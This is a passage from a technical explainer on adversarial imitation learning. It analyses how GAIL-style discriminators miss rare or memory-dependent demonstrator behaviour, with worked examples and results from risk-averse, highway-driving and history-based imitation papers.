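| Demonstrator | 5 m/s, 1 m to the left | 10 m/s, centred | 0% |
| Constant imitator | 9.95 m/s, 0.01 m to the left | The same | 1% |
| Mirror-image imitator | 14.90 m/s, 0.98 m to the right | 9.90 m/s, 0.02 m to the left | 1% |
| Misplaced caution | 10 m/s, centred | 10 m/s, centred, but 5 m/s and 1 m to the left as often as the demonstrator | 1% |

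All four drivers have an average speed of 9.95 m/s and an average offset of 0.01 m to the left, so d_F is exactly zero for each imitator. With γ = 0.999, each imitator's expected total cost is 10, while the demonstrator's is 0.

The bound does not rule this out, because δ is too large. At 9.95 m/s and 0.01 m to the left, the cost is 1 beside a pedestrian and 0 on an empty road. Any function of speed and offset has the same value in both cases, so it is wrong by at least ½ in one of them. Then 2δ is at least 1, which is already the largest gap this cost allows.

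A richer class of functions of speed and offset can expose more imitators, but not all of them. Adding the squares of speed and offset exposes the constant imitator, whose speed never varies. The mirror-image imitator matches the demonstrator's averages of those squares and of the product of speed and offset, but cubes would expose it. No function of speed and offset can expose the imitator with misplaced caution, because it uses each combination of the two exactly as often as the demonstrator. Only a discriminator that also receives the pedestrian's position can do that, so a larger network doesn't help if the recordings omit that position.

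If the cost itself is added to F, C becomes 1, δ becomes 0, and the distance rises from zero to 0.01. The best accuracy in the class is still 50.5%, so a developer who stopped training when accuracy fell to 51% would accept all three imitators, even though the class contains the right cost. For a rare harm, d_F has to be small compared with how often the harm could occur.

### Whether a list of costs is enough

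Matching a list of costs can still be the right approach. Swamy and colleagues point out that if the class contains the demonstrator's true objective and the imitator matches the demonstrator's average on every cost in the class, the two perform equally well. Other differences, such as driving at 10.01 m/s instead of 10, then don't matter.

Matching average costs also takes far less data than matching the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 independent pairs are enough to estimate the demonstrator's averages for 10 costs, each between 0 and 1, to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For 1,000 costs, about 53,000 pairs are enough. Unlike the error bound for the Wasserstein distance, these numbers don't depend on how many dimensions the states have.

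This idea is older than GAIL. The 2019 paper by Xu and colleagues compares two early methods that use k features. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's method (2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as k·log k. For Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's method (2007), that number grows only as log k. The difference fits the value-gap bound. Abbeel and Ng limit the sum of the squared weights to 1, which lets C be as large as √k, so d_F must be √k times smaller, and that takes k times as much data. Syed and Schapire use positive weights that sum to 1, so C is 1. Their bound also has a term, corresponding to 2δ, for a reward that the features only approximate.

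An imitator can even be safer when it matches less of the demonstrator's behavior. Swamy and colleagues describe a toy task in which a demonstrator flies a drone through a forest, sometimes passing a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. An imitator that matches the average action flies straight into the tree. When they instead chose moments that reward swerving in either direction, the imitator got through the forest.

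But the people who chose those moments already knew that trees were the danger. Often nobody has listed the safety costs that matter. A careful human driver avoids many harms without ever naming them, which is a large part of why one would imitate a driver instead of writing down a reward. A guarantee that covers only listed costs loses that benefit for the unlisted ones. The explicit penalties that some researchers have added for driving have the same limitation, since somebody has to think of each harm first.

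A large discriminator can compute an enormous number of functions that nobody has named, and the bound covers these too. This is the best reason to prefer a large network over a handful of features. However, the bound on an unnamed cost depends on its C and δ, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the cost is. The cost might need very large weights, or it might depend on something that the discriminator never receives. An engineer can check for both problems when the cost is named, and can also measure it directly on the imitator's own runs. The guarantee for an unnamed cost depends on an untested assumption that the network could approximate it with moderate weights.

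## Rare events in simulated control and highway driving

Suppose a delivery robot is trained to copy a demonstrator who stops to ask for help in 1% of episodes. The imitator never asks. Otherwise it behaves identically, so the episodes with a request for help turn into ordinary ones. Let the discriminator see whole episodes and choose from every possible function. The distances between the two are then:

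| Measure | Value | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0035 | 0.693 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | No limit |
| Forward KL | Infinite | No limit |

TV is 0.01 because P and Q differ most in the probability they give to asking. For Jensen-Shannon, the average distribution M gives asking a probability of 0.005. KL(P‖M) is then 0.01·log 2 + 0.99·log(0.99/0.995), or 0.0019, and KL(Q‖M) is log(1/0.995), or 0.0050. Their mean is 0.0035, about half a percent of the maximum. Reverse KL is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Only forward KL is highly sensitive to the omission.

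The best possible discriminator has an accuracy of 50.5% and a loss of 0.690, against 0.693 for guessing. Confirming a gap this small takes a large sample. The gap is even smaller for GAIL's discriminator, which receives single state-action pairs. If asking takes one step of a 100-step episode, the total variation distance falls to 0.0001 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence to about 0.000035.

The distance is small because the episodes in which the demonstrator asks are rare. The discriminator class already contains every function, and the best one picks out all of those episodes, so a larger network would not help here, although it would help against an imitator that replays stored points.

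### Why training does little to restore a missing behaviour

If the imitator learned to ask exactly as often as the demonstrator, GAIL's objective would improve by 2·JS, or 0.007. Many trivial flaws worsen it by about as much. For example, if the demonstrator's average speed varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, an imitator that drives 0.17 m/s too fast incurs about the same loss.

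The imitator also learns only from its own episodes. If only the demonstrator asks, a perfect discriminator would assign an unlimited reward to asking, but an imitator that never asks never receives that reward.

Suppose instead that the imitator still asks once in 10,000 episodes. The best discriminator then gives asking a cost of −4.6 and everything else a cost of −0.69. That is a generous reward, but if each update uses 100 episodes, 99% of updates contain no example of asking. To see the average effect, let q be the probability of asking and suppose the network controls its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The average push on the log-odds is

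q · (1 − q) · (difference in cost)

which comes to about 0.0004. Behavioural cloning, which minimises forward KL, pushes with a strength equal to the difference between the two probabilities, here about 0.01. That is 25 times as much.

Adversarial training is better at removing behaviour than at restoring it. Suppose the imitator does something in 1% of episodes that the demonstrator never does. TV and Jensen-Shannon are the same as before, but the imitator now receives the penalty in 1% of its own episodes. The average push to stop is 0.007, about 18 times the push to restore asking.

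Cloning can copy only what the recordings contain. With 25 recorded episodes, there is a 78% chance that none shows the demonstrator asking for help.

### The worst tenth of the runs

Whether a missing 1% matters depends on what happens in those episodes. Suppose the imitator breaks something worth 100 in each of them, and the demonstrator never breaks anything. The imitator's average cost is only 1 per episode. Finance has two standard measures for the bad end of such a distribution. The value-at-risk (VaR) at 10% is the cost that 90% of episodes do not exceed, which is 0 here. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 10. For a total cost Z and a tail that makes up a share α of the runs,

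CVaR(Z) = min over ν: ν + (1/α) · E[max(Z − ν, 0)]

The minimum is at the value-at-risk. This form is convenient for training because it expresses the tail as an ordinary average plus one extra number, ν, and gradient descent can lower both.

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) used CVaR to compare GAIL with its demonstrators on five simulated tasks. Reacher is an arm that reaches for a target, Hopper hops on one leg, HalfCheetah runs, Walker walks on two legs, and Humanoid requires the policy to set 17 motor commands from 376 inputs. The demonstrators were the trained policies that Ho and Ermon had used, with between 18 and 240 recorded runs per task. The group also tested its own method, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, which adds a multiple of the CVaR to GAIL's objective. The true cost is unknown during training, so the method applies CVaR to the discriminator's cost. The policy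 therefore receives an extra penalty for the tenth of its runs that look least like the demonstrator's.

The results below use the benchmark's own cost and a 10% tail. Lower costs are better, and good runs on four of the tasks have large negative costs.

| Task | VaR: demonstrator | VaR: GAIL | VaR: risk-averse | CVaR: demonstrator | CVaR: GAIL | CVaR: risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 7.28 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
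| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the demonstrator on every task except Walker, and the risk-averse method improved on GAIL on every task. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the risk-averse method also had a better CVaR than the demonstrator, which is good performance but not closer imitation.

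Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the CVaR averages only the worst five or so. On Walker, a typical run has a cost of about −5,400. If a run with an early fall has a cost near zero, one extra fall among those five raises the CVaR by about 1,100, which is roughly the difference between GAIL and the demonstrator. GAIL's result on Humanoid is harder to attribute to one or two unlucky runs, because its VaR is also far worse. A tenth of its runs have a cost of −2,641 or more.

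### A tail no worse than the demonstrator's

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code but did not see such poor tails. This did not surprise them, because the simulated tasks are deterministic and only the policy adds randomness. They also noted that one of the published gradients for Risk-Averse Imitation Learning is a single number, which does not seem correct, and they fixed it in their own tests. Their main objection is that the method compares the imitator's tail with the demonstrator's average, and so ignores how much risk the demonstrator takes.

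Their own goal is an imitator with the lowest average cost among those whose CVaR is no higher than the demonstrator's. Because the true cost is unknown, the discriminator searches for the cost on which the imitator does worst by comparison:

max over f: [mean + λ·CVaR of the imitator] − [mean + λ·CVaR of the demonstrator]

Both terms use the total of f over a run, and λ sets the weight of the tail. If this maximum is at most ε, the imitator's combined figure is at most ε above the demonstrator's for every cost in the class. This does not bound the CVaR alone, because a better average can make up for a worse tail. The full problem also searches over λ, but Lacotte and colleagues tried a limited number of values. As with GAIL, the guarantee holds only if ε bounds the largest gap in the class.

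They also prove that ordinary matching is not enough to control tail risk. If the Wasserstein distance between two occupancy measures is at most δ, the worst-case gap in CVaR is at least δ/α, where α is the fraction of runs in the tail. With δ = 0.01 and a tail of 1%, the gap can be 1 or more. CVaR divides by the size of the tail, so a harm that is negligible in the overall average can dominate the average of the worst runs.

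Risk-sensitive training helps with added harms but does little for omissions. If the robot never asks for help and its other episodes look normal, then for any total cost between 0 and 1, its CVaR can exceed the demonstrator's by at most 0.01, no matter how small the tail. The gap is this small because 99% of the demonstrator's episodes follow exactly the imitator's distribution, so nearly all of the imitator's bad episodes have counterparts among the demonstrator's. If the imitator instead adds a harm in 1% of episodes, the gap can be 0.1 for a tail of 10% and 1 for a tail of 1%. Risk-sensitive training therefore penalises a failure to ask for help only if the failure makes episodes visibly worse. If a robot delivers the wrong medicine without noticing, its episodes might look normal to any discriminator that doesn't receive the label.

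For their experiments, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks, recorded 100 demonstrations of each and set the tail at 30%. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one of the two pushes sometimes came out with a random strength of up to eight times the normal one. In Walker, they added noise to the costs. These averages cover the last 100 policies of each training run and ten repetitions, and lower is again better:

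| Method | CartPole: mean | CartPole: CVaR | Walker: mean | Walker: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −333 | −294 | −7,651 | −6,440 |
| GAIL | −296 | −109 | −6,542 | −5,341 |
| Risk-Averse Imitation Learning | −315 | −163 | −6,894 | −6,012 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | −319 | −208 | −6,921 | −6,111 |

On CartPole, GAIL achieved 89% of the demonstrator's average score but only 37% of the demonstrator's score on the worst runs. An evaluation that reported only averages would have missed most of this failure. On Walker, GAIL fell short by similar proportions on both measures, so averages do not always understate failure on the worst runs. On a fourth task, which involved a swinging pendulum, no method came close to the demonstrator's performance.

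Much of GAIL's poor tail performance on CartPole came from instability between updates. When Lacotte and colleagues averaged results over only the ten policies with the best CVaR, GAIL's CVaR improved from −109 to −258. But choosing those ten policies requires knowing the true cost, and adversarial imitation is meant for cases where the true cost is unknown.

### One imitated car in recorded traffic

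Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Stanford applied GAIL to human driving. They wanted to fill simulators with realistic drivers so that developers could test self-driving cars against them. They used NGSIM, a public dataset that records every car's position ten times a second, for 45 minutes on each of two US highways. The quality of such a test depends on how realistic the simulated drivers' rare behaviour is, because rare behaviour causes most dangerous situations.

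Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, put one model-driven car among cars that replayed their recorded paths. They ran 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times each, and compared GAIL with cloning, two simpler statistical models and a hand-written controller. They counted hard brakes, defined as slowing by more than 3 m/s², partly because the replayed cars did not always react properly to the model-driven one, which inflated the number of collisions.

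A version of GAIL whose policy had a memory came closest to the human drivers on lane changes, collisions and time spent off the road. Cloning was more accurate over the first two seconds, but then its errors built up and it tended to leave the road. GAIL was less successful at reproducing hard braking, and Kuefler and colleagues write that its policy "rarely takes extreme actions".

A small discriminator is an unlikely explanation. Acceleration is one of the two actions the discriminator receives, so even a tiny network could check whether it is below −3 m/s². The imitator's times to collision with other cars had a distribution close to the human one, which is evidence against the explanation that it got into fewer emergencies. Its overall distribution of accelerations was also close to the human one. This fits the arithmetic for the robot, where a distribution can match well overall while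 missing a rare part.

The success on collisions and off-road driving may be partly due to how the simulation worked. A scene ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove backwards, and the policy's reward at each step, −log(1 − D), is always positive. With D at ½, a car that crashed three seconds into a ten-second scene would lose 70 steps of reward at about 0.69 each. This setup rewarded the policy for staying on the road whether or not doing so looked human, but gave it no similar incentive to brake hard as often as people do.

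A model that rarely brakes hard can still be unsafe. The simplest model in the comparison drew its actions from a fixed distribution, regardless of the traffic. It only drove straight and never braked hard, so it had a high collision rate.

Adversarial imitators do not always avoid extreme actions. The Klask player erred in the other direction and lost its expert's restraint.

### A hundred imitated cars

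A simulator needs many realistic drivers, and the single-car policy got rapidly worse as it controlled more of the cars. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, attribute this to a change in environment. During training, the other cars follow human paths. When the policy drives them too, each car meets neighbours that make small mistakes, and these mistakes spread.

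The proposed remedy, parameter-sharing GAIL, trains one policy to drive many cars together. Training adds ten cars every 200 rounds and finishes with 100. In 20-second tests with 100 controlled cars, this policy collided less, drove off the road less and braked hard less often than the single-car version.

When Kuefler and colleagues controlled one car among recorded human drivers, too few hard brakes suggested that a human reaction was missing. With 100 imitated cars, however, a hard brake often results from another car's error, so a lower rate suggests calmer traffic. The rate alone cannot show whether a policy brakes when it should. Testing that would require comparing how humans and imitators respond to the same emergency.

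### Penalties in place of imitation

The shared policy still crashed, left the road and braked hard more than the researchers wanted. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation*, therefore added explicit penalties. Their method, Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, has the same initials as Risk-Averse Imitation Learning but works differently. It does not look for the worst runs. Instead, a designer lists bad events and sets a price for each:

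- R for a collision
- R for being at least 0.1 m off the road
- R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s²

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty counts. A smoother version applies penalties before an event occurs, starting half a metre before the edge of the road and at a deceleration of 2 m/s². In a search between 0 and 5,000, the best values of R were 2,000 for the plain version and 1,000 for the smooth one.

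Penalties give rare events more weight in the objective. If a discriminator's output lies between 0 and 1, collisions in 0.1% of steps can add at most 0.001 to the average gap in its output. With R = 2,000, the same collisions add 2 to the average penalty. The researchers also argue that penalties keep the policy from wasting its exploration on bad states.

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bring the single-car, multi-car and penalised results together. The highway papers show their rates as bar charts without figures in the text, so this table gives only the direction of each difference:

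| Comparison | Collisions | Off-road driving | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with memory against human drivers, one controlled car | Closest match of the models tested | Closest match of the models tested | Too rare |
| Parameter-sharing GAIL against single-car GAIL, 100 cars | Fewer | Less | Less |
| Reward Augmented Imitation Learning against parameter-sharing GAIL, 100 cars | Fewer | Less | Less |

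As expected, the penalised events became rarer. The penalties also brought lane changes, time gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds closer to the human data, although none of these was penalised. Cars trained with the penalties also stayed nearer to the recorded drivers' positions and speeds. This is probably because a crash or swerve disturbs the surrounding traffic, so preventing one makes nearby cars behave more realistically too.

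Even so, the penalties change the method's objective. The 2019 paper includes a theorem about the limit in which the penalised events are forbidden outright. If both networks can represent every function and the discriminator is optimal in every round, training converges to the occupancy measure closest to the demonstrator's among those that never contain a forbidden event. The imitator can therefore match human drivers who never do these things, but if they sometimes do, it cannot recover that part of their behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a truncation effect.

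Truncation is harmless when the event is driving off the road, because the recorded drivers stayed on it. Hard braking is different, because careful drivers do it when a car cuts in or traffic stops suddenly. The penalty treats braking that prevents a crash the same as braking that careless driving made necessary.

The designer's penalties can also have unintended effects. The penalty for a hard brake is R/2, half that for a collision, but penalties apply at each step and the simulator runs ten steps a second. One second of hard braking therefore incurs a penalty of 5R, five times that for one step of a collision. Unless the collision also lasts several steps, or ends the run and forfeits later reward, the penalties alone would favour crashing.

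For these three events, the designer's judgement partly replaces the human example. This is often worthwhile, because nobody wants a simulated driver to crash merely for lack of data. But the imitator's safety on these events now depends on the penalties and not on how closely it resembles a careful human.

### Cautious drivers and the average driver

Some drivers are cautious all the time rather than only on rare occasions. The 2020 paper also describes an experiment with four kinds of driver on a simulated oval track. Passive drivers were slow and kept long gaps, aggressive drivers were fast and kept short ones, and the other two mixed these traits. GAIL was trained on 960 five-second recordings of these drivers. When it took over a car, it kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average style.

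Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute this to GAIL's tendency to seek modes. The label fits loosely, because an imitator that sought a single mode would settle on one of the four styles, not blend them. Either way, a cautious driver gradually stops being cautious, even though cautious driving is common in the recordings.

A modified method, Burn-InfoGAIL, did better, staying closest to the real drivers for the longest time in 30-second tests. Before taking over a car, it infers the driver's style from a stretch of that car's recorded driving and gives the style to the policy as an extra input. The recording shows how the driver has been behaving, which the current traffic scene may not reveal.

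## Demonstrators with memory and discriminators that see one step

Besides a driver's usual style, a recorded state may leave out what a person remembers, such as what they have promised, what they have checked and how much they have spent. If the demonstrator has such a memory, GAIL's discriminator, which takes one state-action pair at a time, can fail completely, even if it can compute every function of a pair.

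### A memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone. For every policy that uses the past, there is a memoryless one with exactly the same occupancy measure. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, credit this fact to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved a general version that also covers infinitely many states and actions. With finitely many, the memoryless policy is

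π̃(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / ρ(s)

where ρ(s,a) is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ(s) is its sum over all actions in state s. In each state, π̃ takes each action as often as the demonstrator does on average, whatever happened earlier.

This works because the environment has no memory either, so the next state depends only on the current state and action. Under any policy, the discounted number of visits to a state s′ is therefore

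ρ(s′) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ · Σ ρ(s,a) · P(s′|s,a)

The first term counts runs that start in s′, and the sum counts arrivals from every state-action pair. Since ρ(s,a) equals ρ(s)·π̃(a|s), the demonstrator's visit counts also solve this equation for π̃. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two policies visit every state and every state-action pair equally often. Without discounting, the theorem needs an extra condition on infinite visit counts.

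Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a demonstrator that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the run. If it repeats the action nine times and there is no discounting, its memoryless counterpart ends the run with probability 1/10 at every step. Both take 10 steps on average, but the demonstrator always takes exactly 10, while the counterpart does so in 4% of runs and stops at the first step in 10%.

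GAIL's usual imitator is memoryless, so perfect training would produce the memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator. The total variation distance between the two occupancy measures would then be 0, and the best discriminator's loss would be exactly log 2. A larger network or more recordings would not change this. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy only among memoryless policies.

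Laroche and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the counterpart can also produce every run of a given length that the demonstrator can. The counterpart therefore fails by producing extra runs, which combine the demonstrator's steps in ways the demonstrator never would.

A group of demonstrators can have this kind of memory even if none of its members does. Suppose ten drivers each have fixed habits and a developer pools their recordings. The current state does not reveal who is driving, but the earlier part of the run might. A single memoryless policy can match the pooled occupancy measure by mixing all ten drivers' habits at every step. This may be part of why GAIL's drivers on the oval track drifted towards an average style.

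### A choice kept and a regular consultation

Suppose a demonstrator tosses a fair coin at the start of a run to choose between two equally good actions, A and B, and repeats the chosen action for all H steps. The state never changes. The imitator tosses a new fair coin at every step. Each takes A with probability 1/2 at every step, so their single-step statistics agree exactly.

Their runs are almost entirely different. The demonstrator produces only two runs, all A or all B. The imitator produces each of these with probability 2^(−H), so the chance that it produces either is 2^(1−H). The total variation distance between whole runs is

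TV = 1 − 2^(1−H)

For H = 10, this is 0.998.

A second demonstrator consults a supervisor every tenth step, from a random starting point. The imitator consults with probability 0.1 at each step. Both consult at 10% of steps on average, but every ten-step stretch of the demonstrator's behaviour contains exactly one consultation. The imitator has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of not consulting in a given ten-step stretch. Over 1,000 steps, it has a roughly even chance of going 47 or more steps in a row without consulting.

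The distance between demonstrator and imitator depends on how many consecutive steps the discriminator receives:

| Consecutive steps | TV, A or B | TV, consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.61 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

In the first case, a discriminator that sees two steps can detect much of the difference, because the demonstrator never switches. In the second case, the best such discriminator is only 51% accurate. It can detect consultations at two consecutive steps, but these are rare for the imitator too.

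Both examples assume that the state leaves out what the demonstrator remembers. If the state included the previous action, or the number of steps since the last consultation, the discriminator could detect both imitators from single state-action pairs. In physical tasks, the state often reflects some of the past in this way. For example, a car's position depends on its earlier steering.

### Costs that depend on the order of steps

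The lost pattern does no harm if every cost is a sum over single steps. Laroche and colleagues prove that the occupancy measure determines the expected total of any such cost, so the imitator and the demonstrator have the same expected fuel use, time above the speed limit, and bill for consultations at $5 each. The value bounds for per-step costs hold here with a distance of zero, even for costs that nobody has listed.

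The imitator can do much worse than the demonstrator on a cost that depends on several steps together. Suppose a purchasing agent has 100 opportunities to buy in a day and a limit of ten purchases. The demonstrator buys at exactly ten of them, chosen at random. The imitator buys with probability 0.1 at each opportunity, independently, so it exceeds the limit on about 42% of days.

A similar failure occurs when an action depends on a check. Suppose a demonstrator tests a backup and deletes the original files only if the test succeeds. The test succeeds 90% of the time. If the state at the time of the decision to delete does not record the result, the imitator deletes the files in 90% of runs, whatever the result was. Since the test fails in 10% of runs, the imitator deletes the files after a failed test in 9% of runs, which the demonstrator never does.

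A promise also links two steps. If the demonstrator in the first example announces A or B at the start, other people can plan around that choice. The imitator would make each announcement as often as the demonstrator does, but would then break it about half the time at each later step.

Even when costs add up across steps, matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure guarantees only the expected total. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a three-step example, retold here in terms of medicine. The day shift gives a dose to half of the patients, chosen at random. The night nurse remembers who received one and gives a dose to everyone else, so each patient gets exactly one. A memoryless imitator that matches the nurse's occupancy measure gives a dose to half the patients at random. The average is still one dose per patient, but a quarter get two and a quarter get none. Any memoryless policy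 in the nurse's place produces a distribution of total doses at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the demonstrator's.

### A robot that takes the object back

*TAD* uses a discriminator that receives even less information than GAIL's. The method trains a robot policy to copy a teacher that puts objects on a plate. The policy acts on camera images and a written instruction, but the discriminator receives only the positions of eight joints at a single moment, without the action, any information about the object, or earlier joint positions. These positions are much the same whether the robot is lowering an object onto a plate or lifting it off.

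One version of the student succeeded at some point in 68.8% of 256 evaluation trials, but only 46.5% ended in success. In one trial, the robot put the object on the plate, grasped it again and removed it. A discriminator that sees one frame at a time would be poor at penalising this, because the fault lies in the order of the frames.

These figures do not prove that the single frames caused the problem. A rival method had almost the same gap, 81.6% against 59.4%, although it used no discriminator and scored the student's actions with the teacher's own probabilities. The teacher's success rate also fell, from 93.8% to 77.3%. Updating the student's policy more times on each batch raised the student's results to 76.6% and 58.6%, with no change to the discriminator's input. The paper suggests richer spatial or temporal features as future work but does not test them.

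### Discriminators of whole runs

The obvious remedy is to give the discriminator whole runs, or at least windows of several steps. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, build such a discriminator out of two policies:

D(run) = q̃ / (q̃ + q)

Here q is the product of the probabilities that the imitator's current policy gives to the actions in the run, and q̃ is the same product for a policy that training adjusts. The label 1 means that the run came from the demonstrator. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in the log-density ratio for whole runs. Once the discriminator is trained, its adjustable policy becomes the next imitator, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

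However, both policies are memoryless. In the A-or-B example, if the imitator chooses A half the time, the best adjustable policy does too. Then q̃ equals q and the discriminator outputs ½ for every run, even though a run of ten identical actions is strong evidence of the demonstrator. A discriminator that receives the whole run still can't use this evidence if it can't represent dependence between steps.

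The imitator needs a memory too. Even if the discriminator can compute any function of a run, a memoryless imitator can't toss a coin once and follow the result for the whole run, as the demonstrator does. One of its best options is to choose A every time, which reduces the total variation distance from 0.998 to 0.5 but omits half of the demonstrator's behaviour. Giving the imitator a memory does not solve the problem if the discriminator still receives single pairs, because the demonstrator's own policy and its memoryless counterpart then get the same score.

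Discriminators of whole runs are also harder to train against. A thousand runs of 100 steps give them only a thousand examples, compared with 100,000 for a discriminator of single state-action pairs. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) report that an earlier method based on full runs learned very poorly, which they attribute to high-variance estimates. The method they introduce, AIRL, uses single pairs instead. Barde and colleagues also recommend windows where run lengths vary greatly, but their windowed version assumes that the demonstrator and the imitator are equally likely to start a window in any given state, which is generally false until the imitation succeeds.

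More input can also make the discriminator's task too easy. An early version of the discriminator in *TAD* received 64 numbers describing both states and actions. Within a few training steps its accuracy approached 99.8%, and the student did not improve. That version differed from later ones in several other ways, so the larger input may not be the cause.

### When the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't

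A demonstrator can seem to have a memory because it has information the imitator lacks. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study demonstrators with access to a fact that is hidden from the imitator and stays the same throughout a run, such as a robot's target speed. An imitator with access to the history can gradually work out this fact.

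Swamy and colleagues' simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct in each run. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. The imitator does not know, but after every pull it receives feedback that is sometimes wrong. For some settings of the error rates, an imitator trained by behavioural cloning with access to the full history picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. They call this latching and cite earlier reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration.

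Latching occurs because the cloned policy treats its own past actions as the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The imitator pulls lever 1 at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that lever 1 is correct is then about 10%. But if the demonstrator had pulled lever 1, the pull would be strong evidence that the lever was correct, and the probability would be 79% despite the feedback. A policy that mistakes its own pull for the demonstrator's will probably pull lever 1 again and treat that pull as further evidence.

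Adversarial imitation can avoid the mistake because it compares the demonstrator with runs that the imitator produced. Swamy and colleagues prove that if policies and discriminators both use the history, and training reduces the largest gap to ε, the imitator's average reward per step ends up at most ε below the demonstrator's as runs get longer. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors over the whole run, and they show that it cannot be improved in general.

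Their theorem requires that the history eventually reveals enough about the hidden fact and that the policy class contains a policy that can eventually match the demonstrator. Early mistakes must therefore be recoverable. This is reasonable for pulling levers, but not for a robot that doesn't know the floor is wet and could fall downstairs before finding out. The theorem also concerns average reward over long runs, so a finite number of severe early failures may not affect the result.

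They also ran experiments with two simulated robots whose target speed was hidden or revealed late. Adding five steps of history made cloning worse. DAgger, which can query the demonstrator during training, did not decline as sharply, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it. The robot experiments did not include an adversarial method, so the evidence about adversarial imitation is mainly the theorem.

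### Inferring the demonstrator's intent

Another remedy is to model the demonstrator's memory explicitly. In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) consider people clearing coloured blocks from a table, some starting with the red block and others with the green or blue. They call the hidden reason for such a choice an intent, which may change during the task. They note that several models of intent can produce the same occupancy measure of states and actions, so matching that measure may give the wrong model.

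IDIL therefore compares how often state, action, current intent and previous intent occur together. The recordings don't usually include intents, so the method alternates between three steps:

1. Use the current model to find the most probable sequence of intents behind each recording.
2. Treat the intent as part of the state and learn which action the demonstrator takes for each combination of state and intent.
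3. Learn how the demonstrator moves from one intent to the next.

In the A-or-B example, two intents that never change would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Reproducing the consultation routine would require ten intents, one for each possible number of steps since the last consultation.

Seo and Unhelkar assume that the set of intents is finite and known in advance. A developer who doesn't know that the demonstrator counts to ten might provide only two intents, and training could not then recover the routine. IDIL also learns from intents it has inferred itself, so an early error could persist. It avoids adversarial training because Seo and Unhelkar consider such training unstable.

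### How many demonstrations a memory can require

With a suitable discriminator and a suitable imitator, the remaining problem is data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that copying an arbitrary history-dependent demonstrator can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For S states and H steps, they construct a case in which

(S − 1)^(H−1) − 1

demonstrations are too few. With S = 11 and H = 6, this is 99,999. Whatever method the imitator uses, the expected total variation distance between its runs and the demonstrator's is then at least 1/(2e), or 0.18, even if the imitator knows exactly how the environment works.

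In the construction, the run starts in a fixed state. At each of the five later steps, the environment picks one of ten states at random, whatever the demonstrator does. This gives 100,000 equally likely histories. The demonstrator takes the same action until the last step, where its action may depend arbitrarily on the entire history. After 99,999 demonstrations, about 37% of the histories have not appeared, and the imitator can only guess the last action for those. With two possible actions, it guesses wrong about half the time, which gives the 0.18.

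If the demonstrator were memoryless, its last action would depend on only ten possible states, and 100 demonstrations would almost certainly include all of them. Real demonstrators lie somewhere in between. Few people follow a separate rule for each of 100,000 histories, and someone who consults a supervisor every tenth step only has to count steps. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible memory, but not one designed for a particular kind of memory.

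### Matching the distribution of totals

As a remedy, Lazzati and Metelli assume a known reward and match only the distribution of its total over a run, which they call the return distribution. In the night nurse example, the total is the number of doses, and a good imitator must give every patient exactly one.

This takes much less memory, because an imitator that tracks the current state, the step number and the running total can reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of totals exactly. It does this by taking each action as often as the demonstrator does in the same state, at the same step and with the same running total. This is the occupancy fact applied to a state that includes the running total. If there are too many possible totals, the imitator can round each reward to the nearest multiple of θ, which adds a Wasserstein error of at most Hθ.

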